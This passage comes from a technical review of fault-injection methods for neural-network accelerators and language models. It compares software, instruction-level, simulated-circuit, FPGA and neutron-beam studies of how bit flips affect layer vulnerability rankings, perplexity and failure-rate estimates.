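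Sun, Coalson and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice tasks, including ARC, where their mixture model was slightly more vulnerable than an ordinary one. It was more resilient when generating text. They explain that a faulty weight corrupts a whole column of its layer's output, which affects every token and changes the router's later choices. A multiple-choice question usually takes only one step, so this initial error decides the answer. The studies differ in ways that could affect the results. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit and compared models of very different sizes, while Sun, Coalson and colleagues flipped two bits and used a community-made model with eight experts. Neither result is strong evidence about mixture models in general.

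Both groups agree that the router is sensitive. It has less than 0.1% of the weights in Phi-3.5-MoE, so random memory faults rarely hit it, and protecting it adds little overhead.

### Which blocks are most vulnerable

These studies don't agree on which blocks are most vulnerable.

| Study | Model | Most vulnerable blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Phi, DeepSeek, Gemma | Last three or four |
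| *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* | Llama3.2, 3 billion parameters | First |
| *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* | GPT-2, smaller version | Two at the start, two near the end |
| *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* | Qwen3 | One isolated block in each model |

In a third campaign, *GoldenTransformer* (2025), single-bit flips in the first ten blocks of GPT-2 raised perplexity significantly only in layer 7, which isn't among the vulnerable GPT-2 layers in the January 2026 study. But the flips hit only fraction bits, where errors rarely do harm, and the test used 30 random seeds on 100 short lines of text. Even if none of the ten layers were vulnerable, there would be up to a 40% chance that at least one looked significant at 95% confidence. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, so the campaign may also have left out the last blocks, which Huang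 and colleagues found most vulnerable.

Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues injected faults during the first token of multiple-choice answers, where an error in the last block affects the answer almost directly. The instruction-level study corrupted registers throughout inference and compared every token, so an error in an early block had more time to spread. A fair test would inject the same faults into the same model and score the outputs both ways.

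The findings on components are more consistent, but the studies injected faults at different sites. Huang and colleagues and Sun, Coalson and colleagues injected faults only inside the blocks, so neither group could have found that the output layer was the most vulnerable. For linear layers, Sun, Coalson and colleagues justify this choice by noting that those layers account for 94% of the computation in Llama2-7B. An engineer who follows both lines of evidence would check the output layer and the down projections first, and would measure the vulnerability ranking of the blocks again for each model.

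### Loss and perplexity as shortcuts

A language model has a natural version of Δloss. The engineer feeds it a fixed text and measures the cross-entropy loss on each next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\Big)$$

Computing perplexity doesn't require judging whether two answers mean the same thing, and every token contributes a number. But the model reads the correct text at every step, even if the fault would have made it write something else, so perplexity doesn't measure how one wrong token can make the rest of an answer wrong.

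A few extreme trials can also distort average perplexity. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random flips of about three in every 10,000 bits left most of 100 trials of a small model near its normal perplexity. Five trials exceeded a perplexity of 100, and the worst reached 6,442, which alone adds 64 to the average. The severe failures involved weights that multiply one unusually large activation, near 6 when its neighbours stay within about 0.2 of zero. Averaging the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, reduces the influence of such trials.

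Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, came closest to checking whether a rise in perplexity goes with task failure. They tested single-bit weight flips chosen by attack algorithms, so the rates don't apply to random faults. In one set of 64 flips in Llama-2-7B, 61 raised perplexity from about 8 to over 1,000, but only one halved the accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In a set for Mistral-7B, only six flips raised perplexity that far, but 44 halved the accuracy.

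The Llama result partly reflects a limit of the accuracy score. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the model's normal accuracy was 47.1%. A model reduced to guessing would lose only 47% of its score, just short of half. Most of the flips also made the model start at least 90% of its answers with something other than A, B, C or D. The accuracy score probably compared only the four letters, so the model could score points without producing a usable answer. Perplexity may have been the better guide to the damage here, though it understated the harm in Mistral.

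Other studies use loss or perplexity without this comparison. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) scored BERT by accuracy and GPT-2 by perplexity, so it doesn't compare the two measures on the same model. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into matrix-multiply instructions during training and observed short spikes in the loss and lasting changes to the weights. Their experiment doesn't test loss as a substitute for another measure, because loss is one of the outcomes that matter in training.

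None of these studies ranked a language model's layers by a loss-based score and compared the result with a ranking by wrong answers. The evidence for Δloss comes from image classifiers, and Liu and colleagues found disagreements in an image transformer, so it can't be assumed to hold for language models. An engineer could run the missing test with the methods already described by injecting the same random faults into each layer twice, first to record the loss on a fixed text and then to count the answers to questions that a fault changed from right to wrong.

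## Whether software injections predict faults in real hardware

A real fault starts in a circuit, which may mask it, spread it over many activations or crash the chip. Software injection, the basis of nearly all layer rankings, skips that stage. In studies that compare it with more realistic methods, its error rates range from 11 times too high to 25 times too low, although it ranks whole networks by vulnerability in roughly the right order.

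### Five levels of injection

| Level | What the fault changes | What the engineer can't see or reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network values | A weight or an activation | Anything the chip does before the error reaches that value |
| Machine instructions | A register or an instruction's result on a real processor | Circuits that programs can't access, such as memory buffers |
| Simulated circuit | Any bit stored in the chip's logic, in a chosen clock cycle | Physical effects that the design code doesn't describe |
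| Working chip | The circuit itself, through the settings of a reprogrammable chip | Most of what happens between the fault and the output |
| Particle beam | Whatever the particles hit | Where the fault landed, and so which layer it hit |

Circuit simulations usually run the chip's register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what every register does in each clock cycle, and they are very slow. In *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026), simulating one pass through ResNet50's first layer on a complete chip with an 8×8 grid of arithmetic units took 1 hour and 16 minutes. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 480,000 hours, or about 55 years, for a low-level simulated campaign on one type of matrix multiplication.

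Injecting faults into real hardware is faster than simulating the hardware. Esposito and colleagues injected 12,032 instruction-level faults on one graphics card in about 96 hours, or roughly 29 seconds each. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (2025), Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues needed about 10.5 seconds per fault on a working chip, mostly to reload its settings, and 2.8 seconds per fault in software.

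A beam test needs a finished chip and time at a specialised facility. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a British facility where about 3.5 million neutrons cross each square centimetre every second, compared with 13 an hour at sea level. An hour in the beam equals about 110,000 years of natural exposure. They tested each network for at least 24 hours and kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs, so that two particles would rarely corrupt the same run.

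Engineers can avoid much of the time that hardware simulation takes by running most of the network in software. Tonetto and colleagues ran each network in PyTorch and simulated the hardware only for the small block of arithmetic that the fault hit. Their campaigns averaged 9.91 hours per network, compared with 9.55 hours for pure software injection. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, can also imitate another chip. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) describes an FPGA version of the NVDLA accelerator with built-in fault injection. It ran ResNet-18 at 2.5 times the speed of a single thread on a desktop processor.

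### One circuit fault, many wrong activations

Accelerators save energy by fetching a number once and using it in many calculations. If a fault corrupts that number, all of those calculations go wrong. He, Balaprakash and Li (2020), in *FIdelity*, worked out the resulting patterns from a general description of the chip, without its RTL code. For each kind of flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, they asked four questions:

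1. For how many clock cycles does the flip-flop hold its value?
2. Which arithmetic units use the value in each of those cycles?
3. For how many cycles does each unit keep using it?
4. Which activations are those units computing?

The answers list every activation that one flipped bit can corrupt. In NVDLA, for example, an input value goes to 16 multipliers at once, each working on a different feature map, so a flip in that value corrupts the activations at the same position in 16 neighbouring feature maps. A weight can stay in place for 16 cycles, so a flip in it corrupts between one and 16 neighbouring activations in one feature map, depending on when the flip happens.

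| Flip-flops in NVDLA | Share of all flip-flops | Activations one fault corrupts in a convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs before the on-chip buffer | 2.5% | All that use the input |
| Weights before the on-chip buffer | 4.8% | A whole feature map |
| Inputs after the buffer | 16.2% | 16 |
| Weights after the buffer | 21.6% | 1 to 16 |
| Running sums and outputs | 37.9% | 1 |
| Local control | 5.7% | 1 |
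| Global control | 11.3% | Many or all in the layer |

The usual fault model, which corrupts a single activation, fits only faults in the flip-flops for running sums, outputs and local control. Together these make up 43.6% of all flip-flops. Local control includes bits that mark a multiplier's result as ready to use. Global control includes the size of the layer and the next memory address. He and colleagues assume that any fault in an active global control flip-flop makes the system fail. When about 10% of a layer's activations were wrong, the final output was correct only about 15% of the time.

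Error patterns differ on other chips. In the grid that Tonetto and colleagues tested, each arithmetic unit passes data to its neighbours, and one control bit makes a unit accept the running total from the unit above. If a fault sets this bit during a multiplication, the unit loses its own total and passes the bit down, so every unit below it goes wrong too. Faults in the upper rows therefore do the most harm. In *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (2023), Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues found the same trend for permanent faults in the weights that flow down a simulated grid.

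Graphics processors run threads in groups of 32, and a fault in the circuit that schedules a group can corrupt all 32. In the beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, most errors in matrix multiplication affected more than one number, and some corrupted a rectangular block of the result.

### How He and colleagues checked their patterns

He and colleagues compared their software fault models with RTL simulations of NVDLA. They injected 10,000 single-bit faults into each of six layers from five networks. Of the 60,000 faults, 10,028 changed the layer's output or made the chip hang. They then applied the matching software model at each of those fault sites and compared the results by hand.

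For all 8,262 faults in flip-flops that hold data, software injection exactly reproduced the wrong activations and their values. For the 138 local control faults, it corrupted the same activation as the hardware fault but gave it a different value, because the fault model picks that value at random. About 9.5% of global control faults were harmless, so the assumption that they always cause a failure is slightly pessimistic.

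This is strong evidence that software can reproduce a circuit fault if the injector uses the right pattern. Flipping a single value is much less accurate, and underestimated NVDLA's failure rate by a factor of up to 25. But the check compared one model of the chip with a more detailed model of the same chip, and every layer ran in FP16. Tonetto and colleagues note that nobody has validated the method on grids that pass data between neighbours, like theirs.

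### Converting to failures in the field

The same study turns propagation probabilities into a failure rate for the whole accelerator:

$$\text{FIT} = R\,N\;\frac{\sum_r t_r \sum_c s_c\,(1-u_{c,r})(1-m_{c,r})}{\sum_r t_r}$$

$R$ is the raw fault rate of one flip-flop, $N$ is the number of flip-flops and $t_r$ is the running time of layer $r$. For each category $c$ of flip-flop, $s_c$ is its share of the total, $u_{c,r}$ is the chance that a flip-flop in the category is idle during the layer, and $m_{c,r}$ is the chance that the network masks the fault. Each layer's term is a vulnerability score that uses running time and active hardware instead of the MAC share.

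At a raw rate of 600 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops, He and colleagues estimated 9.5 FIT for the object detector Yolo. The flip-flops take up about 2% of a self-driving chip, so the researchers allowed them 2% of the chip's 10 FIT limit, or 0.2 FIT. The estimate is almost 50 times that allowance.

The formula also shows how control faults can change a layer ranking. Suppose layer A takes 60% of the running time and layer B takes 10%. Faults outside global control change the output 0.5% of the time in layer A and 5% in layer B. With NVDLA's mix of flip-flops, all of them active, the scores are:

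| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Global control unprotected | 0.0705 | 0.0157 |
| Global control fully protected | 0.0027 | 0.0044 |

If a chip's global control circuits are unprotected, layer A ranks as the most vulnerable, mainly because it runs for longer, so faults in those circuits are more likely to occur during it. Protecting the circuits puts layer B first. Software injections that only corrupt activations can't measure control faults, so their ranking is more useful for chips that already protect these circuits.

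A beam test gives a failure rate more directly. The engineer divides the number of errors by the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre, then multiplies by the natural flux and by a billion hours:

$$\text{FIT} = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{neutrons per cm}^2}\times 13 \times 10^9$$

If a chip made 100 errors in 24 hours in the beam described above, its error rate at sea level would be about 4.3 FIT. With only 100 errors, the 95% margin on that rate is about 20%. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative rates, to protect commercially sensitive information, so nobody can use their published data to check a predicted FIT value.

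Neither method covers manufacturing defects. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) cites industry reports of up to a few faulty cores per several thousand servers. To estimate a failure rate for defects, an engineer has to start from fleet data like this and also know how long the servers ran.

### Rates that are too high and rates that are too low

Tonetto and colleagues injected 500 transient faults into ten INT8 networks for each layer and input, once in software and once in the simulated circuits of an 8×8 grid. The table shows the share of faults that changed the top class.

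| Network | Software | Simulated circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2.11% | 0.60% | 3.5 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.76% | 0.29% | 2.6 |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |

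The rates measured by software injection were too high for every network, because a software injection always corrupts a value, while the circuit masks some faults before they can corrupt one. For example, a fault in a weight has no effect if the hardware multiplies that weight by zero.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compared the errors a neutron beam caused in the object detector YOLOv3 with those caused by instruction-level fault injection on the same type of graphics processor. Injected single-bit flips caused far fewer errors that changed the detected objects than the beam did. Injecting a mix of bit flips, random values and faults across whole groups of threads caused 3.5 times as many of these errors as single-bit flips in FP16 and 8.7 times as many in FP32, which was close to the beam result.

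That agreement is weaker than it looks. The researchers injected faults only on images where the beam had already caused a harmful error, which probably raised the error rates from software injection. They also injected the same number of faults of each kind, although particles don't cause each kind equally often. The result supports the claim that single-bit flips are too mild more strongly than the claim that this mix of faults is right.

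Software injection overstates failure rates to the extent that it leaves out the circuit's masking of faults. It also leaves out the worst kinds of damage, which pushes its estimates down. Whether the estimates end up too high or too low depends on which faults a study includes. Tonetto and colleagues injected faults only into the arithmetic grid, so they left out the global control faults that dominated the estimates by He and colleagues.

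In the beam tests, error-correcting memory cut silent errors by 14% to 22% in three networks, but the share of silent errors that changed the detections rose from 8% to 61% in YOLOv1. The memory corrects most of the small errors that a single injected bit flip imitates, but not the large blocks of errors that begin in unprotected logic.

### When the best protection changes with the level

Esposito and colleagues tested whether software injection leads to the right choice of protection method. They used LeNet-5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, each without protection and with three methods that limit the range of activations (Ranger, Adaptive Clipper and Swap ReLU6). At the instruction level, they forced single bits in a graphics processor's registers and arithmetic units to stay at 0 or 1. They calculated an error rate by dividing the number of times the stuck bit changed a value by the number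 of times the processor used the register. They then corrupted weights and activations in software at error rates within the same range.

For ResNet18, at the higher of two error rates, the accuracies were:

| Protection | Software, weights | Software, activations | Stuck bit in an arithmetic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 43.92% | 80.37% | 42.53% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 41.26% | 75.96% | 50.35% |
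| None | 30.66% | 73.99% | 67.27% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 30.64% | 70.97% | 71.70% |

Both software tests put the four versions in the same order, and the hardware test exactly reversed that order. An engineer who chose Ranger based on the software results would have lost almost 25 points of accuracy compared with no protection.

Only some of the paper's results support its conclusion that the ranking of methods changes completely. For LeNet-5, the order at the same error rate was identical in all three tests. For MobileNetV2, Ranger came first for corrupted activations and for stuck bits, while Swap ReLU6 came first for corrupted weights. The paper's results section names Swap ReLU6 as the best method for MobileNetV2 under software injection and Adaptive Clipper as the best at the instruction level, but its conclusion reverses the two.

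The experiment matched the number of wrong bits but not their positions. A stuck bit repeatedly corrupts the same position, while the software campaign spread its weight errors at random. The experiment therefore shows that error rate alone doesn't determine the outcome. It compared protections rather than layers, so the effect on a layer ranking could be smaller or larger.

### Fourteen networks on an AMD accelerator

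Buccellato and colleagues tested AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit on a Kria KV260, a small board with an FPGA. They flipped single bits in the memory that defines the FPGA's circuits, so each fault stayed in place until they reloaded the chip. They tested fourteen image classifiers with the same 5,000 hardware faults, running 500 images per fault. For each network, they also used software to inject 5,000 faults into the weights and 5,000 into the activations.

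| Effect of the fault | On the chip | Software, weights | Software, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Confidence changes only | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| 1 to 50 images change class | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 50 change class | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection underestimates the impact of faults. This holds for faults that have some effect, since 90% of those on the chip changed at least one class, compared with 25% of those injected into activations in software and 50% of those injected into weights. When every fault is counted, software injection into weights changed a class more often than faults on the chip did, at 49.7% compared with 12.5%. Most of the faults that had no effect on the chip were in configuration bits that don't control any active circuit.

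The hardware and software tests also differ in number format, as well as in the level at which faults are injected. The networks ran in INT8 on the chip and in FP32 in software, and a flipped exponent bit in FP32 can do far more damage. The researchers suggest that software injection might still approximate faults in data well, as opposed to faults in the circuit's configuration.

Their most relevant result for rankings is that the mix of outcomes was similar for all fourteen networks on the chip but varied widely between networks in software. A broken circuit damages any network that runs on it, and it would also damage every layer that uses it, so a layer ranking is probably less useful for persistent circuit faults than for transient ones. Most accelerators have no configuration memory, so the rates apply only to FPGAs.

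### Does the order of layers survive?

None of these studies ranks the layers of one network at two levels and compares the rankings. A neutron beam alone can't rank layers, because the engineer sees only the final output. Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2019) came closest in *Selective hardening for neural networks in FPGAs*. They used exhaustive fault injection to find the most vulnerable layers of two small classifiers, built three copies of only those layers and put the chips in a beam. They report that this masked 40% of faults with 8% overhead in one network, and 68% with 45% more chip area in the other.

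Tripling a layer adds two copies, so if the voting logic is small, an 8% overhead means the protected layers took up about 4% of the circuit. Protecting that 4% masked 40% of faults, which suggests that the injections found layers that really were vulnerable. However, the researchers injected faults into the FPGA implementation, so the beam test supports ranking layers by hardware-level injections more than ranking them by flipping activations.

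The ten networks that Tonetto and colleagues tested give an indirect estimate of how much of a software ranking survives:

- The absolute rates do not. They were 1.6 to 10.9 times too high, and no single correction factor would fix them.
- The shares do not survive well either. If the ten networks were layers with equal amounts of arithmetic, the two DeiT models would have 64% of the total vulnerability in software and 32% in the simulated circuit.
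- The order mostly survives. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83, and the least vulnerable network is the same in both. The most vulnerable one is not.

Among the eight convolutional networks, the ratio between software and circuit rates varied by a factor of about 3.4. If it varies as much between layers, two layers whose software scores differ by less than a factor of about three could rank in the opposite order on real hardware. The variation may be smaller within one network, because its layers share a chip and a number format. Tonetto and colleagues injected faults into every layer at both the software and circuit levels, so their data could show how much the ratio varies between layers, but they report only the totals for each network.

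### The case for software injection

Software injection is still the fastest way to run tens of millions of trials. He et al. estimate that a statistically sound RTL campaign on their networks would take more than 100 million processor hours, whereas they made 46 million injections with their software models. Engineers can also use software injection before a chip exists, while they are still choosing the network and the number format, which is too early for beam tests or on-chip injection.

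Injections that don't model specific hardware are also useful. A fault pattern from NVDLA doesn't apply to a grid in which faults run down the columns, and a result from either would mislead an engineer designing different hardware. A flipped activation doesn't exactly represent any chip, but it lets researchers compare networks under identical conditions.

Comparisons between sampling methods depend least on whether the injected faults are realistic. Ruospo and colleagues injected every possible weight fault into ResNet-20, which gave them a fixed set of faults with a known failure rate. A sampling plan is good if it can be used to estimate that rate accurately from 1% of the faults, even if real hardware would never produce them. The same plan could then be used to sample a more realistic list, such as the fault patterns from *FIdelity*.

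Speed is now a weaker reason to inject faults in software, at least for open designs. Simulating the circuit took Tonetto and colleagues an average of 6% more time, so an engineer who has the RTL code can check the top few layers in little extra time. Many engineers don't have that code. AMD keeps the design of its accelerator confidential, so Buccellato and colleagues had to work out which configuration bits belonged to it before they could inject any faults. For language models, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* used instruction-level injection, a compromise between accuracy and speed that requires a real graphics processor but not its design.
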